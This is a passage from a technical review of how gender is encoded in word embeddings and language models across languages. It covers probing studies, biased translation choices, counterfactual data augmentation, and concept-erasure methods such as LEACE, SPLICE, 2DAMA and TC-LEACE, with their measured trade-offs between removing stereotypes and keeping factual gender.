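| English translations of the Italian pairs | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English translations of the German pairs | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

In Italian, most of the difference seems to come from grammar. But more than half of the German difference also appears in English, so German nouns of the same gender were probably closer in meaning to begin with. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) reports a significant correlation between the gender and meaning of inanimate nouns in 18 languages.

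Gonen and colleagues then tried a standard method for reducing bias in English vectors, which sets each word's position on the line from "she" to "he" to zero. This worked for the positions of the Italian nouns, but the difference between same-gender and different-gender pairs only fell from 0.057 to 0.049. Changing the training text worked better. For Italian, they put the words around each noun into the masculine, and for German they used dictionary forms. Small oversights left some gender information in the text. For example, their software listed the Italian "dei" and "delle", two forms of the same word, under different dictionary entries until they corrected it.

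Grammar can also distort tests for stereotypes. One common test checks whether career words lie closer to words for men, and family words closer to words for women. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) reports that in Spanish this stereotype had an effect size of about 1.0, which was not statistically significant, compared with 1.9 for grammatical gender. When the test used only masculine nouns, the career–family difference almost disappeared. A researcher who happened to choose masculine career words and feminine family words could therefore mistake the effect of grammatical gender for a stereotype.

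### Two directions instead of one

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, tried to separate the two by building one direction for grammatical gender and another for the gender of people, which they call semantic gender. They worked with Spanish and French, in four steps:

1. They collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine common nouns. Most name things, but some, such as "woman", name people.
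2. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the line that best separates two groups relative to the spread within each. This line is the grammatical direction g. It predicted the gender of nouns left out of the calculation with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.
3. They took pairs such as "mujer" (woman) and "hombre" (man), subtracted one vector from the other, and found the main line p along which these differences vary.
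4. They removed the part of p that lies along g, which leaves the semantic direction s:

s = p − (p · g)g

The overlap p · g was 0.389 because "mujer" is feminine in both grammar and meaning. If g is (1, 0) and p is (0.389, 0.921), then s is (0, 0.921).

Nouns such as "map" and "spoon" mostly lie near zero on s. "Enfermero" (male nurse) and "enfermera" lie on opposite sides, which is correct, because one means a man and the other a woman. Zhou and colleagues therefore don't count leaning to one side as bias. They count a pair as biased if one form leans further than the other:

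bias = | |lean of masculine form| − |lean of feminine form| |

If "enfermero" is at +0.2 and "enfermera" is at −0.5, the bias is 0.3. Moving both up by 0.15 puts them at +0.35 and −0.35, which reduces the bias to zero. The words are still 0.7 apart, so their vectors still distinguish a male nurse from a female one.

In the real vectors, feminine job titles leaned further than masculine ones. The best correction reduced the total imbalance in Spanish from 3.69 to 0.31. It helped less on a translation task based on analogies such as "good" is to "buena" (the feminine form) as "doctor" is to "doctora", where the last word had to be found. A score of 1 means that the right word always came first. The correction lowered the score for masculine answers from 0.69 to 0.64 and raised the score for feminine ones from 0.21 to 0.35, so about 60% of the gap remained.

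Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings*, applied the idea to BERT-type models, which give a word a different vector in each sentence. They used about 6,000 nouns for things in each of Spanish and French, and 100 pairs of job titles such as "actor" and "actriz". They computed a grammatical direction as the difference between the average vectors of masculine and feminine nouns. Removing it shrank the gap between those nouns by 93% and preserved 82% of the gap between the job titles. Removing a direction found with linear discriminant analysis shrank the noun gap by only 44%. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that a difference in averages could work better than a probe's direction for changing a model's output.

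Xiao and Li define their measure inconsistently. One definition measures the gap along the direction they have just removed, where it must be zero for every word. The 82% makes sense only under their other definition, which uses the semantic direction. They also didn't test stereotypes. "Actriz" should still look feminine after the grammatical part is removed, because an actress is a woman.

### A Dutch model that overlooks "the woman"

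Dutch has largely lost the distinction between masculine and feminine nouns for things, but many job titles still have a feminine form. A "verpleegster" is a female nurse, while "verpleger" was once only masculine and is now also the general term. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) trained a small BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, then trained a probe on words such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen). The probe identified gender with over 92% accuracy.

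Next they took 5,148 short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber) and checked whether the probe placed the vector for the job title on the side of the person's stated gender. The table shows how often it did.

| Sentence | Job fits the stereotype | Job goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Man, general title | 93% | 40% |
| Woman, general title | 60% | 9% |
| Woman, feminine title | 97% | 83% |

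When a woman in a Dutch sentence had a stereotypically male job and the general title, the title's vector fell on the male side 91% of the time, even though the word "woman" came just before it. Mewes and colleagues found only weak occupational stereotyping in German, where the article and noun usually repeat a person's gender, unlike the general Dutch title.

This doesn't prove that the model lost the information that the person is a woman. The probe read only the vector for the job title, and an attention head could still retrieve her gender from "vrouw" when the model produces a pronoun. Klein and colleagues did not test the model's output. The effect of the feminine titles is also hard to interpret, because "koningin" and several other words used to train the probe have feminine endings themselves, so the probe may partly detect the ending.

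Klein and colleagues accept that their single direction mixes word endings with stereotypes. They can't use Zhou and colleagues' solution because Dutch nouns for things don't fall into the masculine and feminine groups that it requires. They suggest inventing job titles, such as "blorateur" and "bloratrice", which have different endings but no stereotype.

### Do models share gender features across languages?

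Developers often test repairs in English first. If a model uses the same gender features for every language, a repair that does little visible harm in English could damage Spanish agreement. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues looked for such shared features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B (*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, 2025). They trained probes for grammatical properties in 23 languages, then used sparse autoencoders to find the 32 features that most influenced each probe. One feature was among the 32 for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

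Changing one gender feature while Llama translated between English, French and German often changed the gender in the translation, for example from a feminine pronoun to a masculine one. But the researchers had to choose the strength of the change separately for different languages, and some attempts produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote.

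A multilingual model seems to share less gender information between languages that divide nouns differently. Danish, for instance, has common and neuter genders instead of masculine and feminine. In *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Schröter and Basirat (2025) trained probes on a multilingual version of BERT, using nouns in one language, and tested them on other languages. Gender information transferred mainly between languages with similar gender categories, and language family mattered less.

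Information about gender can also show up in how a model describes objects. In *What an Elegant Bridge* (2024), a language model supplied adjectives for nouns. A simple classifier could predict a noun's grammatical gender from the adjectives better than chance, and it also worked across languages. Grammar may have influenced the adjectives, but since gender correlates with meaning, they could also reflect what the objects are like.

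*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tested stereotypes about people, which none of these experiments did. It used three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one question, a grandson and his grandfather try to book a cab by phone, and the text indicates that the grandson is struggling with the app. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the grandson in English, Spanish and Turkish, but named the grandfather in Dutch.

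The researchers trained probes to distinguish texts that end with the right answer from texts that end with the stereotyped one. The probes did best in the middle layers, while the estimated influence on the model's answer peaked in the last layer, 36–53% of the model's depth later. Some delay is expected because the last layer feeds directly into the answer. The probes may also have detected that the stereotyped answer contradicts the text.

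Tumurchuluun and colleagues then ablated features one at a time and measured the change in bias in English, Spanish and Dutch. They counted an effect as stable if its standard deviation across languages was less than half its average size. Only 6–18% of features had stable effects, depending on the set of sparse autoencoders. Some ablations increased bias.

The experiment covered six social categories, including gender, age and disability. The researchers describe 38 Llama features for gender, 34 of which respond to pronouns, words such as "women" and "men", or family roles such as "mother". A model needs this information to get factual gender right. The researchers selected these features because the features responded differently to stereotyped and other answers, but did not check whether ablating them damaged grammar.

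Brinkmann and colleagues found extensive sharing of grammatical features across languages, while Tumurchuluun and colleagues found that few of the features they ablated had stable effects on stereotypes across languages. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but if both results hold, a repair developed in English could disturb Spanish agreement without removing a Spanish stereotype.

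### When a translation has to choose

The English sentence "The doctor is there" doesn't indicate the doctor's gender. A German translator normally has to write "Der Arzt ist da" for a male doctor or "Die Ärztin ist da" for a female one. Making the article agree with the noun is a legitimate use of gender, but the English sentence doesn't determine which noun to use, so the translator has to guess.

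Suppose that 60% of the doctors in such sentences are men. A translation program could follow one of three rules:

| Rule | Right for men | Right for women | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the commoner form | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Use each form as often as it applies | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When a text doesn't state a carpenter's gender, the most accurate rule is to always use the masculine form. In the WinoBias statistics, 98% of carpenters are men, so this rule would be right 98% of the time but wrong about every woman. Removing the stereotype from the model doesn't solve this. In the toy model, it brings the probability of "he" to 0.50 when the text states no gender, but the program still has to print either the masculine or the feminine form.

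The choice of gender in a translation can also affect any system that uses the translation. *Beyond Content* (2025) reports that image generators depicted men 73% of the time on average when the prompt used a masculine form, compared with 22% for gender-neutral English. Feminine forms raised the share of women from 28% to 38%.

WinoMT, a test that Gabriel Stanovsky, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer published in 2019, covers the easier case in which the English sentence indicates the person's gender. It reuses sentences from WinoBias and Winogender, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the procedure". "Her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should have "la doctora". A program finds the word that translates "doctor", determines its gender from its form and the words around it, and checks whether that matches the pronoun. The original experiment tested four commercial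 translators and two research systems, and all of them made gender-biased errors in all eight target languages. Those systems predate today's language models, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

WinoMT mostly tests whether a translator keeps to a stated fact. We could not infer from a perfect score how the translator handles "The doctor is there", which has no single right translation. Developers have three main ways to avoid guessing in such cases.

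The first option is to offer both masculine and feminine forms, as Google Translate has done for some short inputs since 2018. This becomes unwieldy in longer texts. A sentence with three people of unstated gender has eight possible versions, and offering readers a choice on every line of a novel would be unworkable.

Another option is to reword the sentence. Dutch has "leerkracht" for a teacher of any gender, and German has "Lehrkraft". But Klein and colleagues note that Dutch has relatively few such nouns, and a neutral phrase for "doctor" can sound like a job advertisement.

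The translator can also prompt the user for the doctor's gender. This is the best option if the user knows the doctor, but it is useless if the user is reading a stranger's email or translating thousands of documents overnight.

All three require the program to detect that the text doesn't state the gender. If the program treats its association between doctors and men as a fact, nothing prompts it to offer a choice or ask a question. So it needs to track whether the gender was stated, which the single number x in the toy model doesn't record.

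### Swapping genders in training text

Another approach is to change what the model learns. In English, a developer can copy each training sentence and swap "he" with "she", so that engineers of both genders appear equally often. In Spanish, changing one word isn't enough:

- El ingeniero alemán es muy experto.
- La ingeniera alemana es muy experta.

Both mean "The German engineer is very skilled", but four of the six words differ. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, automated the conversion. Their program analyses the sentence's grammar, changes the gender of the noun, works out which other words must change, and produces the new forms. For the third step, it scores each possible set of grammatical labels:

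score = product of agreement(word, word it depends on) × keep(word)

"Agreement" is high when the labels of two connected words fit together. "Keep" is a bonus for leaving a word's label unchanged. Once "ingeniera" is feminine, its agreement with a masculine "el" is so low that it outweighs the bonus for keeping "el", so the article becomes feminine too. "Es" (is) has no gender, so it stays the same. The program learns the agreement scores from ordinary sentences with grammatical labels and needs no examples of converted sentences.

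It produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the nouns the researchers had changed themselves. But it found only 74% of the gender labels that needed changing in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It did particularly badly on phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), because it failed to link both nouns to the same person.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained small language models on Wikipedia text with different kinds of swapping. The table compares the probability of "el ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) with the probabilities of the correct feminine phrase and an ungrammatical mixture.

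| Training text | Compared with "la ingeniera buena" | Compared with "el ingeniera bueno" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 times as probable | 99 times as probable |
| Only gendered nouns swapped | 47 times | 0.5 times |
| Whole sentences converted | 7 times | 147 times |

After the simple swap, the model assigned the ungrammatical phrase twice the probability of the correct masculine one, and its preference for male engineers was no weaker. Converting whole sentences reduced that preference and made the ungrammatical phrase less likely. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, this conversion reduced stereotyping, measured as the logarithm of such probability ratios, by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5 in Spanish.

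This approach suits languages with grammatical gender because the model still trains on gender agreement, but with more examples of women engineers. It addresses only the evidence problem. A model trained this way still encodes that "la ingeniera" refers to a woman, and the balanced text doesn't prevent a later hiring score from depending on her gender.

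## Can the stereotype be erased from a representation while the fact stays?

Researchers have tried to remove stereotypes and keep facts since 2016, when Bolukbasi and colleagues published *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* They removed the gender direction from the vectors of words such as "nurse" but left alone words such as "king", whose meaning includes a gender. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that much of the bias survived. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to other stereotypically female words, so a classifier could recover the stereotype.

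A list of exempt words wouldn't be enough for a transformer anyway, because a single vector can mix fact and stereotype.

### Removing a concept with the least change

A representation has *linear guardedness* for gender if no linear classifier can predict gender from it better than a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that this holds exactly when the vectors for women and the vectors for men have the same average. A linear classifier can do no better, on average, than if every vector were replaced by the average of its group. If the two averages are equal, this replacement would give the classifier the same input for everyone, so it could only make a constant guess.

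Equal averages also mean that the vectors have zero covariance with gender. Let x be a vector, let z be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and let p be the share of women:

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p) × (average x for women − average x for men)

Many changes would make this zero, including replacing every vector with zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear change that does it while moving the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. Assume for simplicity that x and z have been shifted so that their averages are zero. LEACE computes the best linear estimate of z from x, written ẑ, and subtracts the part of x that rises and falls with it:

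new x = x − ẑ · Cov(x, z) / Var(ẑ)

For a best linear estimate, Cov(ẑ, z) equals Var(ẑ), so the covariance of the new x with z is Cov(x, z) − Cov(x, z) = 0. The change is also the smallest possible. Any linear function of x that is uncorrelated with z is also uncorrelated with ẑ, so the change must remove the part of x that varies with ẑ and can leave the rest unchanged.

LEACE removes a single direction for a concept with two values, such as gender when it is labeled male or female. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment with 18 word classes, LEACE removed 17 dimensions from BERT's representations. The original method removed 360 and still left some information about word class.

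They also tested LEACE on *Bias in Bios*, a 2019 dataset of short web biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. A classifier predicted the person's occupation from BERT's representation of the biography. For each occupation, they compared the share of women the classifier identified correctly with the share of men. LEACE reduced the typical gap from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

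Then they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors. Accuracy recovered to 78.1%, but the gap widened again to 15.8 points, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. The gap widened even though no linear classifier could predict gender from those vectors on the data used to fit the eraser.

### Keeping a second signal

LEACE takes no account of what a developer wants to keep. If a word's factual gender correlates with its stereotype, removing the stereotype also removes part of the fact. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore add a condition. Their method, SPLICE (also called SPLINCE), looks for a matrix P that satisfies both of these:

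P · Cov(x, z) = 0

P · Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y)

Here z is the signal to erase, such as a word's stereotype, and y is the signal to keep, such as its factual gender. Among the matrices that remove the vectors' covariance with z and preserve their covariance with y, SPLICE uses the one that changes the vectors least. Such a matrix exists unless the two covariances point along the same line.

An example with two numbers per vector shows the difference. It uses whitened coordinates, which are rescaled so that each has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated. Suppose the concept to erase has the direction (1, 0) and the signal to keep has the direction (0.6, 0.8). For a vector (a, b), the two methods give:

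LEACE: (a, b) → (0, b)

SPLICE: (a, b) → (0.75b, b)

LEACE and SPLICE both turn (1, 0) into (0, 0), so both erase the concept. But LEACE turns (0.6, 0.8) into (0, 0.8), while SPLICE leaves it unchanged. The SPLICE matrix has the rows (0, 0.75) and (0, 1).

Neither result depends on a, so SPLICE retains no more information than LEACE. SPLICE only fills the first position with an estimate based on b. This helps a later part of the model whose weights stay the same. For example, weights of (0.6, 0.8) give the vector (0.6, 0.8) a score of 1. The score falls to 0.64 after LEACE but stays at 1 after SPLICE.

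A reader that can be retrained doesn't need this help, because it can put more weight on b. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two erasers remove the same directions, a linear reader retrained on the output of either will make the same predictions, provided it is trained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). With such a penalty, SPLICE can still have an advantage because the reader needs smaller weights.

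SPLICE's advantage over LEACE appeared in *Bias in Bios* when the researchers made gender and occupation strongly associated. In their most unbalanced training set, 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. LEACE left only 7% of the squared covariance with occupation, while SPLICE kept all of it by design and led to higher accuracy on a balanced test set. On the full dataset of 28 occupations, the association was weaker, and the two methods performed about equally well after retraining.

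### Stereotype and fact in the last layer

The last step of a language model compares the final vector h with fixed word vectors, such as u(he) and u(she). Holstege and colleagues applied the erasers to h in three Llama models, using 320 nouns for people, mostly occupations, from Bolukbasi and colleagues' dataset. Each noun has a factual score for how far its meaning fixes a gender and a stereotype score for how far people associate it with one. Both scores run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). For example, "waitress" has a low (female) factual score, and "plumber" has a high (male) stereotype score.

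The researchers fitted the erasers on 219 of the nouns and tested them on the other 101, in prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". They then estimated how much each score contributed to the choice of pronoun:

log( P(he) / P(she) ) = k + b(stereotype) × stereotype score + b(fact) × factual score

The table shows e^b, the factor that multiplies the odds of "he" over "she" when a score rises by one point. A factor of 1 means no effect. The third model is listed as Llama 3 8B in the paper's results but as Llama 3.1 8B in its appendix.

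| Model | Eraser | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.7 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.1 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | None | 3.84 | 20.2 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 16.3 |
| | SPLICE | 0.81 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.0 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.7 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.4 |

This is the clearest success so far at removing a stereotype while keeping the fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stereotype's effect nearly vanished. SPLICE kept 88% of the effect of factual gender and LEACE kept 69%, measured on the equation's logarithmic scale.

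In the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE increased the effect of factual gender well beyond its original level. In one extreme case, applying SPLICE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B raised the factor for factual gender from 15.7 to 78.2. The two-number example suggests why. SPLICE turns the vector (0, 1) into (0.75, 1), which is longer, so a fixed reader can respond to it more strongly. It may do no harm for a model to call a king "he" with more confidence, but SPLICE is then amplifying the fact rather than preserving it.

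On WinoBias, SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other erasers in two of the three models, mainly on anti-stereotypical sentences. Its performance there declined as the researchers applied it to more layers. They suspect that the second condition became too demanding because it required SPLICE to preserve a separate signal for each of 40 occupations.

### Editing the weights instead

Erasing a direction from h requires an extra step whenever the model runs. DAMA, a method from 2024, instead makes a one-time change to the weights of feed-forward layers in the upper part of the network. For each of these layers, it computes which output vectors would make "he" or "she" most likely, then adjusts the weights so that stereotypes in the input no longer correlate with those outputs.

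*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) introduced 2DAMA, which combines DAMA with LEACE and adds a step to protect factual gender. The method uses 219 occupations that have no factual gender to identify the stereotype, and 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen" to identify the fact.

They support the method with a theorem. If representations covary with the stereotype and with the fact in directions at right angles to each other, erasing the stereotype with LEACE leaves the covariance with the fact unchanged. In the two-number example, the fact would have to lie along (0, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The theorem also assumes that stereotype and fact are independent given the representation, although the proof doesn't use this assumption.

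The proof has a gap because it assumes that a right angle in the original coordinates is still a right angle after whitening. Whitening can stretch the space, which changes angles. The right angle has to exist after whitening, as Holstege and colleagues point out for their own method.

Limisiewicz and colleagues accept that the theorem's assumptions are unlikely to hold in a real model, so they give up the guarantee and use a threshold t. They find the directions in which the representation covaries with either signal and apply this rule to each:

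erase the direction if its covariance with the stereotype > t × its covariance with the fact

With t = 0.05, a direction is kept only if its link to the stereotype is less than a twentieth as strong as its link to the fact. The preprint swaps the two signals in the sentence that introduces the rule, but the results fit only the version given here, because a low t erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype and raising t preserved more of the fact.

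In the twelve edited layers of Llama 2 13B, the rule erased 304 to 782 directions per layer and kept 12 to 22. Factual gender was concentrated in a few directions with high covariance, while the stereotype was spread over hundreds. The two signals are therefore partly separate even in upper layers, but not enough to erase the stereotype alone, since the edit also removed 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender.

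The next table shows how strongly each score affected the models' output, measured as P(he) − P(she). The last column is the effect of the fact divided by the effect of the stereotype, so a higher value means better separation.

| Model | Version | Stereotype | Fact | Fact ÷ stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 0.234 | 0.311 | 1.33 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.118 | 0.171 | 1.45 |
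| | 2DAMA | 0.128 | 0.187 | 1.46 |
| Llama 2 13B | Original | 0.244 | 0.322 | 1.32 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.098 | 0.159 | 1.62 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.119 | 0.206 | 1.73 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 0.262 | 0.333 | 1.27 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 0.084 | 0.157 | 1.87 |
| | 2DAMA | 0.140 | 0.209 | 1.49 |

In Llama 2 7B, 2DAMA reduced the effect of the stereotype by 45% and the effect of the fact by 40%. It preserved more of the fact than DAMA with LEACE did, but also more of the stereotype, as a milder edit would. The protective step clearly improved the separation only in Llama 2 13B, and it worsened the separation in Llama 3 8B.

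These figures may overstate the damage to factual gender. If an edit makes "they" more likely after every noun, P(he) − P(she) shrinks toward zero for both kings and nurses, even if the model still distinguishes kings from queens as well as before. Veloso and Schütze saw a similar effect when they switched off neurons in Llama. Holstege and colleagues measured the ratio of "he" to "she", which doesn't have this problem, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

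The edits had modest side effects. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.3 to 23.7, and accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by 2.7 and 0.5 points.

### What happens in translation

Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited ALMA-R 13B, a translation model based on Llama 2. They used prompts in which the model must choose between masculine and feminine forms, such as "der" and "die" in German. On WinoMT, which tests whether a translation keeps a gender stated in English, they measured how much higher F1 was for pro-stereotypical than for anti-stereotypical sentences (the stereotype gap) and for men than for women (the gender gap). Here 2DAMA uses t = 0.05.

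| Language | Version | Stereotype gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Original | 30.5 | 3.7 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 20.5 | 10.0 |
| | 2DAMA | 22.6 | 3.3 |
| Czech | Original | 26.3 | 2.1 |
| | DAMA with LEACE | 21.6 | 17.7 |
| | 2DAMA | 18.0 | 14.6 |

The right threshold, t, depends on the language. Protecting factual gender worked in German, where the stereotype gap shrank by about a quarter and the gender gap stayed small. In Czech, the same edit greatly widened the gender gap. Raising t to 1 lowered the Czech gender gap to 7.2 points, but in German it turned a small advantage for men into a 10.1-point advantage for women.

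Edits also affected languages other than the one in the prompts. Editing with German prompts reduced the stereotype gap in Russian from 10.2 to 4.0 but raised the Russian gender gap from 25.7 to 31.3. Editing with English prompts raised the German gender gap from 3.7 to 11.1. These results support the worry that an edit developed in English can damage how a model handles gender in a language that marks it more often.

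Overall translation quality from English fell slightly. On COMET, an automatic quality score out of 100, German went from 86.7 to 85.1 and Czech from 89.7 to 88.5.

### Two guarantees that exclude each other

The returning gap in *Bias in Bios* has a mathematical cause, which no improvement to LEACE could remove. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, published the proof in November 2026. It concerns two guarantees that a developer might want:

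- Overall guardedness: the average vector is the same for all women as for all men.
- Guardedness within each task label: it is the same for female and male nurses, and the same for women and men in other jobs.

Suppose a linear score identifies nurses, and 30% of the women in the data are nurses but only 10% of the men. The score could satisfy the guarantee within each label by averaging 1 for nurses of both genders and 0 for everyone else. It would then average 0.3 for women and 0.1 for men overall, which violates overall guardedness.

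In general, let π(women) and π(men) be the shares of women and men who are nurses, and let g(nurse) and g(other) be the average scores of nurses and others. If gender makes no difference within either label, the averages are:

women: g(other) + π(women) × [g(nurse) − g(other)]

men: g(other) + π(men) × [g(nurse) − g(other)]

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

difference = [π(women) − π(men)] × [g(nurse) − g(other)]

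The first bracket is the association between gender and occupation, and the second is the task signal. Overall guardedness requires their product to be zero. So if gender and occupation are associated, the score can satisfy both guarantees only if it no longer distinguishes nurses from others.

An eraser that enforces overall guardedness and keeps the task signal therefore has to create a difference between women and men within at least one label. In the example, it could subtract 0.2 from every woman's score. Women and men would then both average 0.1, but a female nurse would score 0.8 and a male nurse 1. This helps explain the result for the biographies, where LEACE equalised the averages of all women and all men, but the gap was measured between women and men in the same occupation.

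SPLICE has the same conflict, since it preserves the task signal by design. The results for the Llama models may show a small effect of this. After erasure, every factor for the stereotype was below 1, so of two nouns with the same factual score, the more stereotypically masculine one got "he" slightly less often. The same arithmetic would produce this if factually masculine nouns also tended to have masculine stereotypes in the data used to fit the eraser. To cancel that overall association and keep the fact, the eraser has to slightly reverse the stereotype's effect.

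### Erasing within each label

He and colleagues propose enforcing guardedness within each task label instead of overall. Their method, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), computes the covariance with the unwanted attribute separately for each label and removes both resulting directions. It leaves the overall difference that comes from the association between the attribute and the task.

This seems a better target for separating stereotypes from facts. With factual gender as the task label and the stereotype as the attribute, TC-LEACE would remove the difference between "nurse" and "carpenter", neither of which has a factual gender. It would not be required to remove the difference between "king" and "queen". In the toy model, this means removing s among sentences with the same c. However, TC-LEACE isn't guaranteed to leave the fact intact, because the directions it removes may also contain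 some factual gender.

He and colleagues tested the method only on images. In their main experiment, hospitals share numerical representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube but only 11% of those without one.

The table gives the chance that a reader ranks a random positive image above a random negative one; guessing would give 0.5. For the tube, the reader is also given the diagnosis, and the comparison covers only images with the same diagnosis.

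| Reader and target | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reader, collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network, collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Linear reader, tube | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Better of the two readers, tube | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE did about a quarter as much damage as LEACE to linear detection of a collapsed lung, and it hid the tube about as well. SPLICE offered no such improvement. For retrained linear readers, its results differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009, as expected from the proof by Holstege and colleagues.

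A linear reader could still detect the tube after TC-LEACE because the guarantee covers only the images used to fit the eraser. When the researchers fitted the eraser on the same images they released, the linear reader scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses, which is no better than guessing. The eraser worked worst on new images of patients without a collapsed lung, because only about 100 of these patients had a tube in the fitting data, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions well. An eraser for biographies would likewise have too few examples of male midwives.

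The benefit of TC-LEACE also depends on a strong association between the two attributes. He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, such as smiling and high cheekbones. For the most strongly associated third of the pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between people who differed in the unwanted attribute. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

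### What a nonlinear reader can recover

Two groups can have the same average and still be distinguishable. Suppose that half of the women's vectors have the value −1 on some coordinate and half have 1, while all the men's have 0. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier learns nothing from this coordinate. But its square is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, and a small neural network can easily approximate that square.

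On the celebrity photographs used to fit the LEACE eraser, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 after erasure, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear probes scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average, depending on the image model, but small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903. A developer who checked the erasure only with a linear probe would wrongly conclude that the attribute was gone.

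The layers that follow an erasure in a language model together compute a nonlinear function. The last step is the only one where linear guardedness matches what the model can compute, so later layers may still be able to use a concept that was erased from a middle layer.

Belrose and colleagues respond to this with *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to the output of the layers already scrubbed. When they used it to remove word classes from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction error rose from 0.66 to 1.84 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.66. A model needs word classes almost everywhere, so this result isn't a good guide to how much removing a stereotype would increase the error. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts.

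Another response is to match the groups' whole distributions instead of only their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, train a projection to make the groups' vectors as hard to tell apart as possible by any statistic. The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer removes more of the concept but also more of everything else. They report better erasure than earlier nonlinear methods, with a moderate loss of accuracy in classifiers that use the projected vectors.

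Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without also destroying useful information, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could encode gender like an encrypted message, and an erasure method would have to decrypt it before removing it.

Even perfect erasure wouldn't remove the conflict between the two guarantees. He and colleagues prove that if gender and occupation are associated, and a representation is completely independent of gender but still informative about occupation, then it must reveal something about gender to anyone who knows the occupation. This can also happen when gender and occupation aren't associated. Suppose that half of the women and half of the men are nurses, and that a code is 1 for male nurses and for women in other jobs, and 0 for everyone else. The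 code alone gives no clue to a person's gender, but the code and the occupation together determine it exactly, and a model that reads a CV nearly always has the occupation.

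## What goes wrong when a model is made blind to group differences?

Erasing a stereotype from a representation can damage the facts stored with it. A developer can also do similar damage by training or instructing a model to treat all groups alike. In 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to a failure to tell fair distinctions from prejudice. It reports another such error, in which Anthropic's Claude gave the same military fitness requirements for men and women.

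Blindness to a group doesn't guarantee an absence of stereotypes about it either. The evidence for this comes mostly from experiments on race.

### Direct questions and word associations

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people reveal when asked their opinion, from implicit bias, which shows up in their associations. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested for both in two versions of Llama 3 70B, a base version trained only to continue text and an aligned version also trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

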